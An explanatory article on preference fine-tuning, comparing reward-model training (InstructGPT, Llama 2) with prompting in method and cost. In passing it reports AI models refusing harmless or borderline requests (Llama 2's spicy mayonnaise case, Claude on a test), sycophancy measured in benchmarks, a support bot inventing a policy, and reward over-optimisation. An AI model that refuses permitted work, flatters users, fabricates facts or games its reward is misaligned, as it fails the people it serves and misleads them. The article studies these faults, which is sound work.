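# Reward models and preference fine-tuning for language models, and what they cost compared with prompting

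## What prompting and fine-tuning change, and which costs to count

Preference fine-tuning changes how a language model behaves by training it on judgements about which of two answers is better. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers use it to turn a program that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions. Prompting is the cheaper and more common alternative, in which the developer changes the text that goes into the model but not the model itself. Either can make a model more reliable, but they cost very different amounts, and developers pay those costs at different times.

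A language model is a neural network trained on large collections of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model predicts again. During training, the computer adjusts the model's numerical settings, called weights, to reduce its prediction errors (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which several of the methods below started, has 175 billion weights. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, whatever a user types.

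A model at this stage is a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, gives the example of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training as an assistant, answers in two sentences and stops. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on a web page containing that request. According to Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Natural Language Processing*,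 a base model given an article and asked for a summary will probably continue the article instead.

The prompt is the text a model receives when it is used. With a base model, the user writes a prompt whose most likely continuation is the answer. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains several questions with their answers, followed by the question to be answered. Türkoğlu reports that GPT-3's accuracy on a trivia test rose from 64.3% without examples to 71.2% with them. On some other tasks, such as judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with examples.

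### Four kinds of unreliable behaviour

Today's assistants have had a lot of training beyond the base model and mostly follow instructions. A hypothetical shop can illustrate where they still go wrong. It sells headphones online, accepts returns for 30 days, and uses a language model to answer customers' emails.

The assistant may invent facts, such as a 90-day returns period for loyal buyers that the shop has never offered. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a similar case from April 2025 at Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. When customers who kept getting logged out wrote to support, an AI system signing itself "Sam" blamed a new login policy that did not exist, and users reported cancelling their subscriptions. A company may also have to pay for a wrong answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the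 airline to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars after its website chatbot gave him wrong advice about refunds. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so the ruling is evidence about liability and not about language models.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, as when a customer insists without evidence that their headphones arrived broken and the assistant agrees by the third email. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for a favourable answer. Across 390 scenarios, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The team designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so everyday rates are probably lower, but the tendency looks universal. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models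 from 17 companies, and every one gave more considerations in favour of the user's initial leaning than against it. The study found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

The assistant may also ignore instructions, such as the shop's rule to ask for an order number before discussing refunds. Long lists of rules make this worse. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as a required first word or a forbidden one, and by 80 rules no model produced an essay that obeyed them all. That is a severe standard, because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would follow all 80 in fewer than two essays out of a hundred. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests models on carrying out tasks in apps, is more relevant to a business. In one part of the test, which added instructions to solvable tasks, 30.6% of the failed attempts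 reached the right result but broke an instruction on the way.

Finally, answers can change with the wording of the question. For example, a model might say no to "Can I return these after five weeks?" but issue a returns label for "I bought these five weeks ago and want to send them back." *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this with 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy. Each model answered every question six times, and the paper estimated the chance that it would get a whole group right on four tries per question. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the chance that four tries drawn from them are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *n*. A single error in six therefore cuts a question's score to 5/15, or one third, and the group's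 score is the product of its four questions' scores.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the test, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 92.4% of groups by the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, in part because it refused some harmless questions. Among the twelve best models, most groups with any error had errors on only one question, and the models got the other three right every time. The variants change names, clause order or picture details, so they are not pure rewordings. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, and more than half of them include an image. A support desk that handles only text would probably see a smaller drop.

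### What the shop can do about it

The shop can start with a system prompt, which is text the developer writes and the software sends with every customer's message. It might contain the returns policy, an instruction never to promise exceptions, and two example replies to angry customers. The model processes this text again for each request and retains none of it afterwards. If the shop extends its returns period to 60 days, someone changes one number in the prompt and the next customer gets the new rule.

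How well prompting works depends on the fault. Pulipaka and colleagues gave eight models a system prompt that put accuracy first, and sycophancy fell sharply in all of them, from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The replies also became colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, Gemini failed to respond properly to users' stated feelings and circumstances 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. Another prompt, which also asked for warmth, reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% with almost no cold replies. However, the team had tuned that prompt against its own scoring rules, so other teams may not do as well on other tasks.

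A prompt can also make a model perform worse when the model lacks the skill the prompt calls for. In a trial for *StateWise* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, kept 89% of the user's current requirements in its first reply and 65% by the eighth. When a system prompt was added telling it to list the current requirements before answering, it did worse on every measure, and its lists matched the correct ones 0.3% of the time.

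Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. In its simplest form, called supervised fine-tuning, the shop's best agents write replies to a few hundred old emails and the model learns to imitate them. Training makes the agents' replies more probable by adjusting the weights θ to maximise the sum of log Pr<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) over all the examples, where *x* is an email and *y* is the agent's reply. This method works well when people can write the right answer themselves, but it is slow when they can only recognise it.

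Preference pairs avoid that problem. A preference pair consists of two answers to one request and a label that marks the better one. Suppose an angry customer emails on day 41 to demand his money back. Answer A apologises and grants the refund. Answer B apologises, explains the 30-day limit and offers a repair under warranty. The manager picks B in a few seconds. Writing a rule that would choose correctly here and for the next thousand emails is much harder, because a program can't compute "firm but kind", and a stand-in such as counting apologies would reward plenty of bad replies. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the full title of the RLHF Book), one of the core reasons preference data works is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The same seems to hold for models that act as judges. In *MENLO*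 (2025), a study of answers in 47 languages, models judged quality more reliably when they saw two answers side by side than when they saw one alone, and picked the better answer up to 18 percentage points more often.

The label records only that the labeller preferred B to A, so both answers might be wrong. Lambert warns that labellers' habits, such as favouring flattery or long replies, pass easily into the finished model.

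With enough pairs, training makes replies like B more likely, even for emails that nobody foresaw. Some methods use the pairs directly; others first train a reward model, which learns to predict people's choices and then scores the assistant's new answers. Either way, the change applies to every later request and takes up no room in the prompt, but it is much harder to undo than a prompt edit. If the shop extends its returns period to 60 days, a model that has learned to refuse refunds on day 41 needs new pairs and another round of training. The shop would do better to keep its policy in the prompt and use training for manner, such as staying warm while holding to a rule under pressure.

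### Where the money goes

Six kinds of cost matter when comparing the two methods. Some arise once per round of work, and others continue for as long as the assistant runs.

| Cost | Prompting | Preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | None, beyond a few worked examples | One-off for each training round |
| Computing for training | None for a hand-written prompt | One-off for each training round |
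| Staff and software | Writing time, mostly one-off | Labelling instructions, engineers and training software, mostly one-off |
| Testing | Recurs with every edit | Recurs with every training round, and has to cover unrelated tasks too |
| Upkeep | Recurs: revise the prompt when the provider replaces the model | Recurs: train again when the provider replaces the model |
| Cost per request | Recurs: the model processes the full prompt every time | Recurs: a shorter prompt, often at a higher price per token |

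Preference labels can cost far more than an outsider would guess. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data as small. The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard much of the early batches while both sides work out what they want. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on such data without using it in a final model.

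Published figures for training compute leave all this out. According to figures Türkoğlu collects, OpenAI used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning of its largest InstructGPT models of 2022, and 60 for the reinforcement learning that followed. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day.) The original training of GPT-3 took 3,640. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put the compute for the procedure at under 2% of that for the original training, and took this as a reason to think that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts.

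Testing costs money under both methods. In an undated guide, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises developers to decide on success criteria and how to measure them before working on the prompt. If answers vary as much as Kelly and colleagues found, one run per question is not enough; their standard requires 16 answers to check one small skill. Fine-tuning requires more testing because it can make a model worse at tasks the training didn't cover. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, got worse at some standard language tests. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in, but some remained, including in translation.

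The same Anthropic guide claims that prompts usually carry over from one model version to the next, whereas fine-tuned models may need retraining. It is right about retraining; a fine-tuned model hosted by OpenAI, for example, runs only until the company retires the underlying model. But the claim about prompts is too optimistic, since Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now has separate advice for individual models and a section on moving old prompts to new ones. Still, revising a prompt is less work than repeating a training run.

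Prompting can cost more per request than using a fine-tuned model. If the shop's system prompt is 2,000 tokens long and 100,000 emails come in each month, the shop pays for 200 million tokens of repeated instructions a month. Training could teach the model to follow some of those instructions without having them in the prompt. Whether the savings cover the cost of training depends mainly on the number of requests.

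These costs vary widely with who is doing the training. Lambert describes laboratories that build leading models as using teams of tens to hundreds of people and spending millions of dollars on data and computing. A general assistant has to handle poems, tax questions and broken code, and somebody must compare answers for each. The headphone shop wants only one habit in one kind of email. It can start with a finished assistant and train only a small set of added weights. Türkoğlu reports that researchers used one such technique to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model in under 48 gigabytes of memory, which a single high-end graphics card can hold. According to Lambert, many newcomers use a model's judgements or somebody else's reward model instead of human labels.

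The shop's system prompt works as well as it does because the laboratory that made the model had already paid for preference fine-tuning. A company in this position is deciding whether to pay for a second, narrower round.

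## InstructGPT: the first full reward-model pipeline, tested against a prompted model

The standard method of preference fine-tuning comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a family of models made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of training. First, GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that people had written. People then ranked several model answers to each request, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

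These parts predate InstructGPT. Lambert traces them to a 2017 project that trained game-playing programs on human comparisons, and to work from 2019 onwards on language tasks such as summarising. InstructGPT applied the method to whatever customers might type. It became the default in OpenAI's paid service in January 2022, and when OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods. OpenAI says it trained the versions customers used on the same human data but with a slightly different procedure, so the figures below are for models closely related to the commercial ones.

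Ouyang and colleagues also tested their models against prompting, by giving GPT-3 the best prompt that two of them could find in an hour.

### Written answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged offensive or upsetting text, ranked answers, and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for people who agreed with them about 75% of the time and whose replies scored about 6 out of 7.

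OpenAI initially had too few instructions to train on. Customers of plain GPT-3 seldom typed requests such as "summarise this article", presumably because it didn't follow them, so the labellers wrote the first requests. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on the labellers' answers, released it in early 2021, and collected what customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Those requests supplied most of the data for the later stages.

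| Stage | Requests used for training | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 (89% from labellers) | A written answer to each |
| Reward model | 33,207 (80% from customers) | A ranking of four to nine answers to each |
| PPO | 31,144 (all from customers) | Nothing |

The written answers were mostly short. Half of those to the labellers' own requests had 18 tokens or fewer. Some of the 12,725 requests repeated an instruction with different worked examples, so there were fewer distinct tasks than requests.

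The team trained the SFT model for 16 passes over this data. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting answers held back from training, which is the usual measure, but people gave higher ratings to versions trained for longer. Prediction error was therefore a poor guide to what people wanted, which is one reason to train a separate model of their preferences.

### Turning rankings into scores

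To produce training data for the reward model, a labeller read a request and four to nine answers, most of them from SFT models. The labeller rated each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as ignoring the instruction, and then ranked the answers, with ties allowed. In the headphone shop, a manager might rank four replies to the customer who wants his money back on day 41, placing the one that offers a repair under warranty first and the one that invents a 90-day returns policy last.

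A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K*−1)/2 preference pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 rankings therefore produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. The labellers had far less to read than if they had judged each pair separately.

These pairs overlap, however, because each of nine answers appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted within a single pass, so it did worse on new rankings. Training on all the pairs from one request in a single step prevented the overfitting. It also took less computation, since the reward model had to process each answer only once.

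The reward model was a smaller GPT-3 with 6 billion weights. The researchers replaced its last layer, which assigns probabilities to the next token, with one that outputs a single number. That number is the score *r*(*x*, *y*) for an answer *y* to a request *x*.

A score means nothing by itself. It gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

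Pr(A preferred to B) = e<sup>*r*<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*r*<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>*r*<sub>B</sub></sup>) = σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

Training adjusts the weights to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises the loss

−log σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>),

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller prefers A. If the labeller does prefer A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller prefers B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The size of the correction depends on how much probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen, so the second case moves the scores almost three times as hard as the first.

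Disagreement among labellers limits how far apart the reward model's scores move. Suppose labellers choose A in 73% of pairs like this one. With a gap of 1 between the scores, the average loss is 0.73 × 0.31 + 0.27 × 1.31, or 0.58. A gap of 3 would reduce the loss when labellers chose A but increase it by more when they chose B, raising the average to 0.86. Training therefore settles near a gap of 1, where the predicted probability of choosing A matches the actual 73%.

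Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Before the next stage, the team shifted the scores so that the answers the labellers wrote averaged zero.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. Two labellers given the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time. In a test that split the labellers into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one person, which makes it hard to tell careless labels from real differences of opinion.

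### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The PPO stage needed no new labels. In each round, the language model answered 512 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the language model's weights. The run took about 500 rounds and produced about 256,000 answers, or roughly eight for each distinct request.

The reward model scores only complete answers, so PPO needs a way to judge the tokens within them. It uses a value model to estimate, at every token, what the finished answer will score. If the estimate partway through was 0.5 and the answer scores 1.5, the tokens that followed become more probable; if it scores −0.5, they become less probable. PPO also limits each update. In OpenAI's settings, once a token in a good answer had become 20% more probable than when the model wrote it, raising its probability further no longer improved the training objective.

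Five hundred small steps can still take a model a long way from where it started. The KL penalty limits the total distance. With it, PPO tries to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>SFT</sub>(*y*|*x*)].

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer *y*, and π<sub>SFT</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before PPO. β sets the strength of the penalty, and OpenAI used 0.02. If each token in a 200-token answer has become 10% more probable than it was at the start, the logarithm of the ratio is 200 × log 1.1, or about 19, and the answer loses 0.38 points. If each token had become twice as probable, the answer would lose 2.8 points. On the reward model's scale, a lead of 2.8 points means that about 94% of labellers would prefer the answer, so a change that large has to improve the answer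 a great deal to make up for the penalty.

The KL penalty is included because the reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones it learned from. If strange text happens to score well, training without the penalty will push the assistant towards it. For example, the shop's reward model might have learned that good replies to angry customers contain an apology. Without the penalty, the assistant could end up sending long apologies with no information while its score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

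Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values for β and had people rate the results. Ratings were poor with no penalty. They were also poor at β = 2, presumably because the model could hardly change. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

PPO is expensive partly because four models have to be in memory at the same time:

- the language model in training;
- the frozen reference copy, for the KL penalty;
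- the reward model;
- the value model, which also continues to learn.

For the largest InstructGPT, the first two models had 175 billion weights each. At two bytes per weight, each copy takes 350 gigabytes, not counting the working data. The training software also kept a more precise, four-byte copy of every weight it was adjusting, which adds 700 gigabytes for the main model alone. SFT needs only the model being trained.

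The reward and value models had 6 billion weights each, or 12 gigabytes. OpenAI had tried reward models with 175 billion weights, but their training was less stable and they would have made PPO require much more compute. In early experiments, the smaller models produced equally good assistants. Later methods save more memory by using fewer models. GRPO needs no value model, and DPO needs neither a value model nor a separate reward model.

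### What an hour of prompting could do

In the main test, labellers compared answers to requests from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). Labellers who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT about as strongly.

But plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline, because it often continues a request instead of answering it. GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt is a fairer comparison. Two of the researchers competed to find that prompt. Each spent an hour trying out openings that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, then entered their best two. The winning opening was the one that gave GPT-3 the highest average score from the reward model. InstructGPT beat this prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, give or take 4 points.

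Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 85% corresponds to a gap of 1.73 points, and 71% to a gap of 0.90. By this measure, two people who each spent an hour writing prompts closed about half the distance between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and closing the rest took 40 labellers, a reward model and PPO. Given the margins of error, the prompts' share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds.

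This comparison may understate how well prompting can work. The same opening text was used for stories, summaries, classification and every other task, whereas a developer with one task could have filled the prompt with examples of it. The test requests also came from people using an early InstructGPT. The team repeated the comparison with plain GPT-3 on requests written for GPT-3 and got similar results, but they left the prompted version out of that test because those requests already contained their own prompting. However, the prompt was chosen in a contest scored with the reward model, so it also benefited from the human rankings.

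The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which consist of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. The resulting models performed only about as well as prompted GPT-3, and InstructGPT beat them 78% and 79% of the time. The training data was a poor match for what OpenAI's customers asked for. Classification and question answering dominate such collections because they are easy to grade automatically, but they made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

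The benefit of the preference stages is clearest in comparisons with the SFT model, 73.4% of which InstructGPT won. Both models had learned from human-written answers, so most of InstructGPT's advantage probably comes from the rankings and PPO.

InstructGPT also made up less. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the text provided, it added invented material 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers also tried instructing GPT-3 to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Adding this instruction to a few-shot prompt raised the share of true answers from 28% to 44%, but the share that was both true and informative stayed at about 25%, so GPT-3 was mostly declining to answer more often. Without the instruction, 69% of InstructGPT's answers were both true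 and informative. The automatic grader used for the TruthfulQA figures overstated the gains from training, and human graders found a smaller improvement.

On toxicity, the training mainly made instructions more effective. InstructGPT's continuations were as toxic as GPT-3's when both models were given the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, without instructions. When both were told to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations. When both were told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic.

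Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the labelling. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers had told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect that the reward model learned this preference and applied it too widely.

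The instructions to labellers also changed during the project. While producing training data, labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed this order for the final evaluation because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when it might cause harm, and gave one user tips on shoplifting.

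### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some tasks that customers rarely asked for. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax because it comes from making a model behave as people want. A large loss gives developers a reason to use the model without this training. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

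| Test | GPT-3 | After PPO | After PPO with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows OpenAI's remedy. During PPO, the team also trained the model to predict passages from GPT-3's original training text. In the formula, this adds a term γ log π(*x*) for each passage *x*, with γ set to 27.8. Labellers liked the answers about as much as before. The team used eight passages for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time.

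A stronger KL penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point, but in experiments with the smallest model, which had 1.3 billion weights, it did not restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. Even a penalty a hundred times the normal strength failed to do so, and it severely reduced the reward.

PPO did not cause all of the damage. The SFT model scored only 15.8 on DROP, so most of that loss could have occurred before any reinforcement learning. Few-shot prompting recovered much of the loss that remained after the remedy. With worked examples in the prompt, the final InstructGPT scored 33.3 on DROP against GPT-3's 35.3, and the two were level on SQuADv2. InstructGPT may have kept the ability to do these tasks but become somewhat worse at recognizing what they required.

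### What it cost, and what the published figure leaves out

Training the largest InstructGPT model with SFT and PPO took 1.8% as much compute as training GPT-3, and PPO accounted for more than 90% of that. Ouyang and colleagues write that data collection and experimental runs also cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they give figures only for the final SFT and PPO runs.

The labelling took a lot of work. The contractors ranked answers to about 51,000 requests, including those set aside for checking the reward model. If each ranking took ten minutes, that would be 8,500 hours of work, or four people working full-time for a year. They also wrote about 14,000 answers and judged the finished models. Throughout the project, the researchers revised the labelling instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room.

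InstructGPT lists twenty authors, and their work included training runs used only to choose settings. To choose a learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each step, the team tried seven values for the smaller SFT models and five for the largest. In PPO without the original text, every run above a certain learning rate broke down. The team also tested five batch sizes and several strengths of the KL penalty, and needed more labelling because people rated many of the results. At full size, they could try only two learning rates for PPO.

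Lower running costs could make up for the cost of training InstructGPT. Labellers preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had its few-shot prompt. The computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the smaller model could run for less than a hundredth of the cost, without a long prompt to process each time. However, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size in human grading on TruthfulQA.

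Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured such gains by estimating how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. They estimate that matching InstructGPT's gain in following instructions would have taken more than 3,900 times as much. On some standard language tests the figure is more than 130, and on many others there was no gain. For few-shot prompting, they estimate a figure of more than 26 on one group of language tests. Prompting required no training, but the added examples meant each request took 5 to 50 times as much computing to process.

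These numbers are rough because Davidson and colleagues worked from published results, ran no experiments, and did not count human labour. They also put InstructGPT's training at 0.31% of the original model's training compute, well below the 1.8% that follows from OpenAI's figures. The estimate of 3,900 mostly reflects how very inefficient it is to teach a base model to follow instructions by making it bigger, and doesn't show that InstructGPT was thousands of times more useful.

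### What has changed since 2022

Developers still start with SFT and use reward models, but Lambert describes several changes to the rest of the process. InstructGPT learned from about 13,000 examples, nearly all written by people. Around a million is now normal, and models generate most of them. Leading developers run many rounds of training, whereas OpenAI's paper describes one pass through three stages. For mathematics and code, they often replace the reward model with an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Some now train separate specialist models and then train a single model to reproduce what each specialist does well. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, learned from nine specialists.

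Fine-tuning's share of computing has also grown. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of what its base model had needed. By 2026, a single reinforcement learning research experiment could take 10,000 to 100,000 hours. OpenAI's figure of under 2% is therefore out of date for companies that build leading models. OpenAI's suggestion that fine-tuning mostly "unlocks" what a base model can already do is also partly out of date. Lambert expects that view to remain correct only for lighter training, such as adapting an existing model to one purpose.

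The prompted model used for comparison has changed even more. OpenAI's researchers prompted a base model, but companies today nearly always prompt a model that has already had this training, so they can't use the 71% win rate to decide whether to add more.

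## Llama 2's million human comparisons, and the move to AI feedback

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of models whose weights anyone could download, and described their training in *Llama 2* (2023). The chat versions went through roughly the same stages as InstructGPT, but Meta collected far more human comparisons. Its labellers made 1,418,091 of them, in 14 weekly batches. They judged each pair separately, whereas OpenAI had derived its pairs from rankings. Meta chose this method so that it could cover more kinds of request.

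Meta had also paid people to write answers, but it stopped at 27,540. When staff compared 180 of these with answers from the SFT model, the model's were often just as good. Meta decided that the labellers' time would be better spent on comparisons.

### Fresh labels every week

A labeller wrote a request, read answers from two different versions of the model, and chose one, marking it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Most comparisons belonged to longer conversations, with an average of 3.9 turns. Meta asked for simple requests at first and harder ones later.

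The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356. Meta was adding labellers, and they got faster with practice, so the final four weeks supplied 55% of the total.

Meta collected new comparisons on the latest model's answers before each round of training, and produced five successive versions of the chat model this way. It couldn't collect all the labels at the start because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Suppose the headphone shop trains a reward model on pairs in which one reply is rude and the other polite. After a round of training, the assistant is always polite. The reward model now has to score two polite replies, one of which promises a refund the shop doesn't give, and its training data contains no comparisons like that.

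For the first four versions, Meta used rejection sampling, which is simpler than PPO. The chat model wrote several answers to each request, the reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the chat model on the highest-scoring one. The third version got worse at writing rhyming poems, apparently because it had learned only from the second version's answers. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Meta used PPO only for the last version, in addition to rejection sampling.

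Labels on one model's answers may be of little use for another. In *A recipe for frontier model post-training*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert says his former team at Hugging Face tried to transfer preference data between models, on a small paid contract, and failed.

### Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

Meta gave labellers separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and trained a reward model for each, because the two goals can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, would be helpful to the person who asked for them, but unsafe. A single reward model would have to learn when to reward such an answer and when to penalize it. The table shows how often each model agreed with the labeller's choice on pairs held back from training, as a percentage.

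| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |

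Many of the pairs were close to ties, which helps explain why the overall figures look poor when guessing would score 50%. Labellers also agreed with each other less on those pairs. Where the labeller saw a large difference, the reward models were right 81% and 94% of the time. Meta considers these the cases that matter most for improving the chat model.

The reward models became more accurate as the weekly batches came in, and their accuracy was still rising when Meta stopped collecting. Larger reward models did better than smaller ones on the same data. As the chat model improved, the labellers' job got harder, because the share of pairs with almost equally good answers grew sharply. Later labels therefore often carried less information, though they cost as much to collect.

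Meta also tested whether a prompt could replace the reward models. It gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, the prompt "Choose the best answer between A and B". GPT-4's choice matched the labellers' on 58.6% of helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of safety pairs. That was about five and six points below the reward model trained for each, but better than the public reward models Meta tried. The prompt included neither Meta's guidelines nor any worked examples, so a longer one could have narrowed the gap.

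Using two reward models didn't resolve the conflict between helpfulness and safety. According to Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, the chat model refused up to 27% of borderline requests in Meta's tests, and users found that it wouldn't explain how to make spicy mayonnaise. Lambert attributes this to over-optimisation, since a reward model that is right only 65% to 75% of the time leaves plenty of room for it.

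Early chat versions of Llama 2 also stopped following standing instructions, such as to play a certain character, as a conversation went on. They followed them 10% of the time by the fourth turn and never by the sixth. Meta attached the instruction to every user message, had the model write replies, and then fine-tuned the model on those conversations with the instruction left only at the start. The new version followed the instruction every time for 20 turns, although the test covered only hobbies and public figures. A developer could probably have achieved much the same by repeating the instruction in every message, though this would have made the prompt longer.

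### The labelling bill

Meta hasn't published what it paid for the comparisons. The best estimate is Lambert's, of about $8 million. He had initially said $20 million or more, but had confused conversations with the comparisons inside them. Dividing $8 million by the number of comparisons gives the price his estimate implies:

1,418,091 comparisons × $5.64 per comparison ≈ $8 million.

In his textbook, Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. At $1 to $10 each, Meta's comparisons would have cost roughly $1.4 million to $14 million. The labels may therefore have cost more than the computing for the original training of all the Llama 2 models. That training took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which would have cost $3.3 million to $6.6 million at $1 to $2 an hour.

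Labels were only part of what Meta spent on fine-tuning. A later Interconnects post puts the total at $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2 and over $50 million for Llama 3.1 a year later. Llama 3.1 had about as much preference data, but its fine-tuning team had around 200 people.

Labellers had to pass four tests before they could start. The first covered grammar, reading and writing. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria 80% of the time. The third had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and candidates had to match Meta's preferences on more than 26. The last required written answers to at least six requests, which Meta's staff marked by hand. Once labelling began, reviewers checked the work, corrected small mistakes, and rejected whatever needed major changes. Meta found that data from different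 suppliers could produce markedly different models, so it couldn't leave quality control to the suppliers.

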